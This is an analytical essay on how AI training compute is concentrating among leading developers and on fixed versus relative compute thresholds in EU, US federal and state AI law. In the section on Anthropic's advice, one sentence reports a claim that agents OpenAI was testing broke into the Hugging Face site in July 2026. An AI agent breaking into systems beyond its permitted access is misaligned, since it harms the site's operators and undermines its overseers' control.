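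The next record could have a similar effect to Grok-3's. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after GPT-6 Astra, about four times as many as the model's training used. If OpenAI used all of them in one run as long as Astra's, the run would reach roughly 3 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The relative threshold would then rise to between 3 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the size of Grok 4's training run, and every developer whose largest run is smaller would leave the frontier count.

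### Closeness in compute and closeness in capability

Since the start of 2025, training compute has not reliably shown which developers lead. The best models have not consistently come from developers near the largest run, and the largest run has not consistently produced the best model.

Grok 4 did not rank first on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in July 2025. Epoch AI gives it a score of 147.4, with an uncertainty range of 144.6 to 150.0. OpenAI's o3-pro, released a month earlier, scored 148.8. GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month later, though it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and therefore less than Grok 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty, but if training compute were the main factor, Grok 4, the largest known run, should have had a clear lead. Transformer reports that some people suspect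 Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had made.

A company can also be a leader even if its largest run used less than a tenth as much compute as the record run. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's largest run between February and May 2025 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used between a thirteenth and an eleventh of the record. Yet an Anthropic model was probably better at coding than GPT-4.5, then one of the two largest models. According to a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and that later ones would be much bigger. DeepSeek's R1, which came close to o1 on some benchmarks, used about a twelfth as much compute as the largest run at the time.

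Spending enough money on training does not guarantee a leading model either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), which assesses the industry in the second quarter of 2026, says that only five companies had been able to spend the billions that a cutting-edge model costs. It judges that OpenAI and Anthropic were leading, while Google, Meta and xAI had achieved less with their spending. Part of its evidence is an informal survey on coding tools, in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Google's Gemini. The survey is weak evidence about other uses, and the article warns against dismissing Google. The same five companies are in or near the frontier count for 2025 and 2026, so a count based on compute would include three that the article doesn't consider leaders.

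Part of the mismatch comes from measuring only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though the final run was smaller. A developer's total compute includes those experiments and the chips that serve its customers, and it ranks the companies differently. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, xAI had the least capacity of the five leading developers, about a third of OpenAI's, though it had done the largest known run. All five had at least a third of OpenAI's capacity, but only OpenAI's largest run was within a factor of three of xAI's.

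In November 2026 the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither has a published compute figure. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-6 Astra used 10^27, those models used less than a tenth as much, and a count of models within a factor of ten of the largest run would leave out most of what Anthropic released that year, including some models that it says advanced the frontier.

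## Whether the frontier is concentrating while fixed levels spread

Between 2023 and 2026 the number of developers above 10^25 FLOP rose from three to at least 12. The number within a factor of ten of the largest run went from three to 13, then fell back to between three and five. One explanation, close to Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument about capabilities, is that training at a fixed scale is spreading while training at the largest scale is concentrating. It has three premises:

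1. Compute gets cheaper, so a run of a fixed size comes within more organizations' budgets.
2. Spending on the largest run grows faster than most followers' budgets.
3. Few organizations can raise or commit the sums that the largest runs need.

If all three hold, the fixed count should rise and the frontier count should fall.

### Cheaper compute

The chips needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $830 million in early 2023 and $330 million at the end of 2025, in 2025 dollars. These estimates assume that the run lasts 100 days at 40% of peak speed, which requires chips with a combined peak of 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits to compare chips that use different formats, and on that scale the run needs 4.6 × 10^20 bit-operations per second. A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 of these in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12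 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year over this period, with a 90% range of 36 to 66%. If that trend continues, the chips for the run would cost about $45 million at the end of 2030, or $26 million to $71 million across Epoch AI's range.

These figures leave out servers, networking and buildings. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The price of an H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so buyers had to wait for the next generation to get most of the saving.

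Most followers rent their chips, and renting became more expensive in 2026. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, compared providers' list prices for an H100. The totals in the last two columns are those prices multiplied by about 69 million H100-hours, the computing time a run of 10^26 FLOP takes at 40% of peak speed.

| Provider | Earlier price per hour | October 2026 price | 10^26 run at earlier price | 10^26 run in October 2026 |
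|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 | $208 million | $277 million |
| Runpod | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 | $228 million | $277 million |
| Amazon, prepaid blocks | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 | $360 million | $414 million |

A customer who wanted 29,000 chips would negotiate a lower price, so the direction matters more than the totals. Other sources found the same direction. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40%. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median listing for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of chips and providers changed. The median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

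SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for Claude, demand for open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, and newly raised money at OpenAI, Anthropic and younger laboratories. This complicates the argument, which treats the two trends as separate, because when the leaders buy more compute than the industry can supply, they raise the price of a fixed-size run for everybody else.

The final run is also only a small part of a developer's spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three developers. Two were Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

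| Developer | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

At these proportions, a $140 million run of 10^26 FLOP implies a research compute budget of $620 million to $1.5 billion, and a run of 10^25 implies $62 million to $146 million. Z.ai and MiniMax could afford only the smaller run, and Z.ai is counted at 10^25 but not at 10^26. A follower may be able to skip some experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share would fit that, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

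Cheaper chips put a fixed compute threshold within more organizations' budgets, but this takes several years, and in 2026 reaching one became more expensive for organizations that rent chips.

### The cost of the largest runs

In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI measured spending on the largest run by the purchase price of the cluster, including servers and cables. It started from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and estimated growth of about 3 times a year. It derived that rate from the growth in training compute, the fall in the cost of computing and the lengthening of runs, rather than fitting it directly to prices. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5 times a year, roughly as expected if compute grows fivefold and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year.

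Few budgets grow that fast. Even the hyperscalers, the richest companies in the industry, have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI in May 2026. They can keep up for now because one cluster is a small part of their spending.

The trend fits individual runs less well. The first phase of xAI's Colossus, which trained Grok-3, cost an estimated $4 billion. If that cost tripled every year, the largest cluster would cost about $23 billion by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI has priced a server with 72 Blackwell chips at $3 million, or about $42,000 a chip, so the 100,000 chips OpenAI used would cost about $4.2 billion. OpenAI said "more than" 100,000, and the price is from 2025, but the hardware for Astra probably cost much closer to $4 billion than to $23 billion. The largest known clusters for a single run have cost about the same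 for 19 months, and the extra compute came from better chips.

Growth in the cost of the most expensive training run, as opposed to the cluster, has slowed similarly. Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch AI's data, finds that this cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That is about 2.7 times a year over the 28 months to Grok 4, but about 2 times a year over the 40 months to July 2026, the latest point on his chart. The chart leaves out runs whose cost nobody has estimated, which by 2026 were most of the big ones.

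Epoch AI's median forecast also has the cluster's cost growing more slowly than the historical trend. The cost rises from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year. At 3 times a year, the cluster would cost about $730 billion in 2030.

The next record may restore the trend. The 400,000 GPUs that Jensen Huang mentioned would cost about $17 billion at the same price per chip. Until somebody trains on a cluster that size, the claim that spending on the largest run grows faster than followers' budgets is well supported only up to mid-2025, with weak support since.

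The leaders' total spending on compute has not slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling. These totals include serving customers as well as research. The number of organizations at the frontier holds up when a follower grows faster than the leader, as Anthropic is doing.

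### Who can raise the money

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Worldwide AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. Companies also need the money early, because a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build.

Hundreds of AI startups have raised $100 million or more, according to Second Thoughts. Any of them could rent the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million. Hardly any could pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP and the experiments around it, let alone the largest runs. The gap between $100 million and several billion dollars is good evidence that few organizations can pay for a run at the frontier.

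The history of entry and exit mostly supports it too. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale, and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers that had joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three came close to the largest run at some point, but only xAI stayed close. Inflection announced Inflection-2 in November 2023, and four months later Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff. Mistral is still in business, but its largest known run is far smaller than the largest overall.

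xAI shows both that entry is possible and how much it costs, since it took the record only after building a $4 billion cluster. By 2026 it had more chips than it could use, and its parent company SpaceX was renting some of them to Anthropic and Google. Second Thoughts describes key staff leaving xAI and leadership churn at Meta. Neither company has left the field, but their troubles suggest that money is necessary and not sufficient. No other newcomer has come near the largest run since. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the other three in the frontier count for 2025, had all passed 10^25 by March 2024.

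A developer can rent a data center that another company builds instead of raising the money to build its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier this way, which is the best argument against the idea that only giant companies can get there. Renting still takes a lot of money. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a developer without that income can't sign the same contracts. So far, no third startup has reached the frontier without owning its own cluster.

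Google and Amazon also get compute more cheaply than the companies that rent from them. They design their own chips and pay roughly what the chips cost to make, without Nvidia's margin. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors the TPU, since an outside customer would also pay Google's margin. The figure is still relevant for comparing budgets, because Google doesn't pay that margin itself.

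Governments can afford training runs that startups can't. The chips for a 10^27 FLOP run would have cost about $3.3 billion at late-2025 prices, which many governments could afford. The clearest case of a state-backed developer so far is state-controlled Saudi Aramco, which only just passed 10^25 FLOP. State money has therefore added to the number of developers past fixed thresholds, but no state-backed developer has a published run within a factor of ten of the largest.

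China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world's AI compute, a share that Epoch AI says has fallen over time. Smuggling makes their total compute harder to estimate. Chinese records for 2024 and 2025 show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion leaving, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At around $28,000 per H100, that would buy at most about 110,000 chips, a little over a third of the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10^27 operations. Chinese firms can keep passing fixed compute thresholds on budgets like these, but to train at the largest scale again they would need a much larger share of the world's chips or much better access to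 chips abroad.

### When the largest run stops growing

The argument holds only if the record keeps moving away from the followers, and it doesn't always. As far as anyone knows, no run broke the record in 2024, and Grok 4 held it from July 2025 until at least September 2026. Josh You told Transformer that the big companies were "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find out which training methods work, so a company can spend more every year without its largest run growing.

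Followers gain on the leaders in such periods, as they did in 2024.

Some leading laboratories also paused training in 2026, and a pause helps followers for the same reason, but the effect is small unless the pause is long. A follower whose compute triples each year increases it by 4% in two weeks and by about a third in three months. If the largest run stayed at 10^27 FLOP and each company grew at that rate from its largest finished run with a published estimate, Meta would come within a factor of ten of it in about 10 months, ByteDance in about 15 and Mistral in about 17. Those runs date from 2024, and all three companies may have done larger ones since, so the real times could be shorter.

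Followers keep the ground they gain during a pause only if the pause also stops the leader from preparing its next run. If OpenAI halts training for three months but keeps installing chips, it can do a larger run when it resumes, and the followers lose most of what they gained. Pauses of a few weeks are therefore a poor explanation for any change in the number of developers at the frontier. An agreed slowdown that lasted a year or more and limited the size of the next run could raise that number by several.

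### Three measures of concentration

One way to measure concentration is to count the developers near the largest run. Kumar and Manning instead measure the largest run's share of all the compute that went into the year's released models. A lower share leaves room for more developers at that scale. A third way is to add up the shares of the world's chips that the top few companies own or use.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
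|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers within a factor of ten of the largest run (year-end) | – | – | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| Largest run's share of the year's training compute | 46% | 15% | 37% | about 10% | at most 37% |
| Five largest owners' share of AI compute | – | – | – | 63% (early) | 71% (end) |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined use, as a share of AI chips sold (year-end) | – | – | – | 9% | 15% |

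The 2023 share comes from Kumar and Manning's figures for that year, which put Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP out of 1.35 × 10^26. The upper limit for 2025 is Grok 4's 37% share of the roughly 1.35 × 10^27 FLOP used by the four models with published estimates above 10^26. Counting the year's other models would lower that share.

The largest run's share has no clear trend. It was high in 2020, low in 2022, high again in 2023 and low in 2024. Kumar and Manning consider their data for 2024 incomplete, mainly because small models are missing. Those missing models probably matter little, since they estimate that models more than a hundred times smaller than the largest use only about 1% of the compute. If large models are missing as well, the true 2024 share was below 10%.

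This measure also describes models, not developers, so the share could fall in a year when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each release several large models, even if no new company joins them. The low share in 2024 does match the developer count for that year, because many companies were close to the record.

According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners' share of chips rose by eight percentage points in less than two years. But owners can rent their chips out, so ownership can concentrate while use spreads to more developers. Use is a more direct measure of whether the frontier is concentrating. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute used between 38% and 51% of the chips then in operation, depending on how long installation takes. These figures rest on rough estimates, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far.

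The measures conflict most for 2024. The number of developers near the largest run rose fourfold that year and the largest run's share fell, both signs of diffusion. But OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. The companies that would do the record runs of 2025 were pulling ahead in capacity before the lead was visible in their models.

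### Concentration or diffusion

Second Thoughts makes the strongest case for concentration at the top. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from an old pattern in the technology industry, where early success attracts customers, investors and talented staff, who bring more success. The pattern doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development, though that would strengthen it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 that compute use would concentrate in the leading companies, with the largest two or three reaching shares of 15 to 20%.

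In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI calculates that if two companies have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they will have 40% in about two and a half years and around 80% within five. Once the leaders use most of the chips, they can't keep growing faster than the chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that continued fourfold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, which it thinks is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the leaders would slow down, and followers with room to increase their share could narrow the gap.

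Kumar and Manning expected newcomers to keep arriving at the largest scale, but their examples have aged badly. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI interprets its data as showing compute becoming "slightly less concentrated in the largest training runs over time", because the total number of notable models has grown faster than the number near the top. This is weak evidence, since most of the extra models are small and use so little compute that they hardly change how it is divided. A better argument for diffusion is the demand for open-weight models, most of them Chinese, which gives developers behind the frontier income that doesn't depend on matching the largest run.

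The evidence that more developers are passing fixed compute thresholds is stronger than the evidence that the frontier is concentrating. Developers that pass a threshold stay in the count, the cost of the chips for a given run fell by more than half in three years, and eight developers passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024. The evidence that the spread is fast is weaker, because few newcomers appeared in the first half of 2025, rental prices rose in 2026, and only three developers have a published estimate above 10^26 FLOP.

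There is strong evidence that money and chips are concentrating at the frontier, but weaker evidence that the number of developers there is shrinking. That number rose in 2024, fell in a single month in 2025, and has probably stayed between three and five since. Any change since that fall is smaller than the uncertainty about Google, Meta and the size of the latest runs. It is therefore safer to say that the frontier has been confined to about five American companies since early 2025 than that it is still shrinking.

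## Fixed, adjustable and relative thresholds in law

A rule that applies above 10^25 FLOP covers at least 12 developers, while a rule for developers whose training compute is near that of the largest run would cover about five. Lawmakers have almost always chosen a fixed threshold, though several left a way to change it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models for serious dangers and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this relative standard is hard to measure, the Act adds a fixed threshold, and regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

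Passing 10^25 FLOP usually determines a provider's duties, but the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or its reach, for example the number of businesses that use it.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The Act doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms let a smaller run match an older model, which is a reason to lower it, but keeping the class limited to the most advanced models is a reason to raise it.

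### Federal rules in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports on computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak, such a cluster could do a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so this requirement, much like the capacity count, was based on the ability to do a large training run. The Commerce Department could change all these thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day in office.

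A few days earlier, the Commerce Department had published the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule for advanced chips and for the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning note that the department's export bureau could change that threshold. The rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting a model does little good when anyone can download a stronger one.

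This made the threshold partly relative, though to the best open-weight model rather than the largest training run. In effect, the threshold was 10^26 or the level of that model, whichever was higher. Judged by compute, the exemption would have changed nothing so far, because no open-weight model has a published estimate above 10^26. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the framework.

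The federal government now relies on developers' cooperation. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 primarily asks developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before a wider release. The law firm Cravath (2026) describes this as voluntary.

### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models whose training takes more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law therefore covers a developer that passes 10^26 only by training an old base model further. It also covers a developer that has only started training a model above the threshold, while the fixed-threshold count includes only finished runs.

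SB 53 also has a revenue threshold. Only a "large frontier developer", one with gross revenue above $500 million a year, has to write and publish a safety framework every year. From 2027, California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions annually and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to pass them.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 costs about $140 million, so the two tests were close together. But $100 million buys more compute as chips improve, so the cost test would have gradually raised the threshold without an amendment. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, a run of 10^26 would drop below $100 million in about ten months. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January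 2027, replaces the cost test with a revenue test of $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also pairs a compute threshold with a revenue test.

A revenue test mainly removes startups. Of the 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP, Inflection would fail a $500 million test, and Zhipu and Mistral probably would too. Saudi Aramco would easily pass on gross revenue but might not on revenue from AI.

### How the designs differ over time

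The table applies four rules to the published compute estimates. The third rule resets the threshold every January to a tenth of the largest run known at that time, and the fourth continuously keeps it at a tenth of the largest run. The counts are minimums. The last column uses the rough figure of 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra.

| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
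| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reset each January | 13 | 14 | 4 |
| Always a tenth of the largest run | 13 | 4 | 3 |

The annual reset gives nearly the same result as the continuous rule, but up to a year later. The January 2025 reset would have come just before the release of Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, so Zhipu, Mistral and others would have kept their duties until the end of the year.

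The designs also cover different kinds of developers. By published estimates, the relative rule leaves out all the Chinese, French and Saudi companies above 10^25 in 2026, so a European regulator using it would have no European company to supervise.

A fixed threshold also means more work for regulators each year. Epoch AI concluded from its projections that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time, and that 10^26 could become difficult to use within a few years. Those projections count models, so the warning is stronger for duties that apply to every new model, such as testing, than for duties that apply once per company, such as publishing a safety framework. The number of developers has risen much more slowly than the number of models.

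### What makes a model dangerous

The choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends largely on what makes a model dangerous.

Some people think a model's danger depends on what it can do. On this view, a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon is no safer because fifty others can do the same, and the wider availability may make things worse. A fixed threshold suits this view because it continues to cover models of a given strength after the frontier has moved on. But as algorithms improve, models can reach that strength with less compute and fall below the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take 10^25 by about December 2025. People who hold this view should therefore want the threshold lowered over time.

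Others think a model is dangerous mainly when it is the first of its strength, because nobody has prepared for it or knows in advance what it will be able to do. By the time other developers match it, researchers have studied its abilities and companies have fixed some of the weaknesses it could exploit, so one more model of the same strength adds little risk. If Pilz, Heim and Brown are right, the leaders will usually find a dangerous capability before others can reproduce it, which gives governments some time to prepare. On this view, regulators should concentrate on developers near the largest training run, and the threshold should rise as the largest run gets larger.

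The next table compares the two views by showing what two legal thresholds would be in December 2026 if regulators had kept each at a constant capability or at a constant share of the largest run. It assumes that efficiency triples each year and that the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP.

| Original threshold | Constant capability | Constant share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023: 10^26 | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^27 |
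| EU AI Act, August 2024: 10^25 | 8 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^26 |

For the US order, the two answers differ by a factor of about 1,500. Keeping the original threshold is a compromise between them, but nobody chose it on its merits. The constant-capability column also depends on the original threshold of 10^26 FLOP being right, and that number was a guess in 2023, since no model had reached it.

Whether a fixed or relative threshold is better probably depends on the danger. Software companies can often fix a security flaw within weeks, so an old hacking ability becomes less dangerous. Defences against disease take longer. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) notes that surveillance systems, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. The case for a relative threshold is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

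Efficiency also matters for international agreements. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal for governments to monitor every cluster large enough to train dangerous models and for developers to publish their algorithmic advances. After Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, backslashN worried that smaller, unmonitored clusters might already be enough to train such models. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.

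### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits that purpose because it can be measured, it is known in advance, and a developer can't easily cut it without getting a worse model. Heim and Koessler argue that tests of the model itself should then determine which safeguards it needs, and they advise against setting safeguards by compute alone.

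*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), written for lawyers, similarly argues that laws have to identify the models that pose the greatest dangers, and that compute corresponds to performance, "with occasional surprising leaps". Those leaps make compute a less reliable filter, because a model can become dangerous without a matching rise in compute.

The most prominent objections in California came from the experts Governor Gavin Newsom convened before SB 53. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) accepted compute as the most attractive cost-based measure, but recommended combining it with others for most purposes, such as risk test results and the number of people a model affects. The experts also wanted lawmakers to be able to change the measure as well as the number. SB 53 has a revenue test, although the experts were sceptical of tests based on a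 company's general size because a small company can build an influential model.

Caputo (2025) objects in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws mostly assume capability comes from larger pre-training runs. But developers have been turning to reasoning models, and the compute those models use when answering doesn't count toward a training threshold. Two developers could train models with the same compute and get very different abilities from them by using different amounts of compute for each answer.

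Supporters of a filter can accept most of this. A harmless model above the threshold means some tests and paperwork for its developer, which is less serious than a dangerous model below it that nobody may examine. This difference favors a low threshold followed by light initial checks. It also makes Anthropic's disclosure a bigger problem for a filter at 10^26 than any of the general objections, because some of the models that Anthropic says advanced the frontier would have fallen below that threshold.

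Regulators could also use a measure other than compute. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. A limit based on loss alone would miss any gains from reinforcement learning.

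### Anthropic's advice and the replies

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point, according to IT之家. Since June 2026 it has recommended a framework for large developers, which would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense.

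Efficiency gains over the nine months between the two recommendations can't explain a tenfold cut, since gains of threefold a year would justify lowering the threshold only from 10^26 to about 4 × 10^25. The cut makes more sense if 10^26 was a 2023 number that was already out of date when California adopted it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in December that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models. He thinks regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single runs. He said that because the rules relied on that threshold, they didn't cover the July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't published compute figures for the models involved, so outsiders can't check this claim.

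Anthropic has turned its framework into a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so a federal threshold could partly replace California's and New York's. Critics who want stricter rules have focused on the override. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argues that the draft isn't the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had said would justify overriding the states.

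The main criticism of the 10^25 FLOP threshold itself comes from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. In October he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he added that the costs could fall on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his point that the threshold is about one hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP he associates with leading models.

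Sacks is right that 10^25 is no longer near the largest run, and many startups could pay for a run that size. But Anthropic's framework would exempt a startup that trained at that scale unless it also met the revenue or spending test. His objection is much stronger if the final bill drops those tests, but it has some merit even if the bill keeps them, because $500 million is also a fixed threshold, adjusted only for inflation. A startup with $50 million of AI revenue that triples every year would pass it in a little over two years.

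Sacks's comparison with 10^27 also assumes that the leading models are the largest ones. Four days after his November remarks, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than a tenth of that much compute. The disagreement is partly about different risks. Sacks wants rules for companies at the frontier, while Anthropic bases its advice on the view that a model's abilities make it dangerous. Anthropic already has to comply with safety rules and benefits when its rivals do too, so its advice deserves some caution, though McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most.

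### Running a relative threshold

None of these laws ties its threshold to the largest run. One practical reason is that regulators would have to know how large that run is. They could require reports from developers in their jurisdiction, but a foreign company might have done the largest run, or the run might have produced a model that its developer uses only internally.

The leader would also have little reason to report its compute accurately. The threshold is a tenth of the leader's own figure, so the leader has the same duties whatever it reports. If it reports too low a figure, the threshold falls and covers more of its rivals.

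Even when companies report accurately, announcing a relative threshold can reveal the size of the largest training run, which companies treat as a trade secret. If a regulator defines the threshold as a tenth of the largest run and announces that it is 10^26, it reveals that the largest run was 10^27. Rounding the threshold to the nearest factor of three would hide most of the detail but make it slightly less precise.

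Under a relative rule, one company's run would also change other companies' duties. A new largest run raises the threshold, so it can only release other developers. Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, for example, would have released ten. However, correcting an overestimate of the largest run can add duties. If regulators believed that the largest run was 10^27 and later found that it was 3 × 10^26, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would then be above it.

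A law could avoid some of this by fixing each model's duties on its release date, so that a later record run wouldn't end the developer's duty to report incidents. It could also reset the threshold once a year, which would let developers plan a run knowing which rules apply. But between resets, the rule would cover developers further and further behind the leader. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of it in January is a fiftieth by December. A developer could then be 29 months behind the leader and still be covered, compared with 17 months just after the reset. If the legislature took three years to update the threshold, as it might where an agency can only recommend changes, the lag could reach 53 months.
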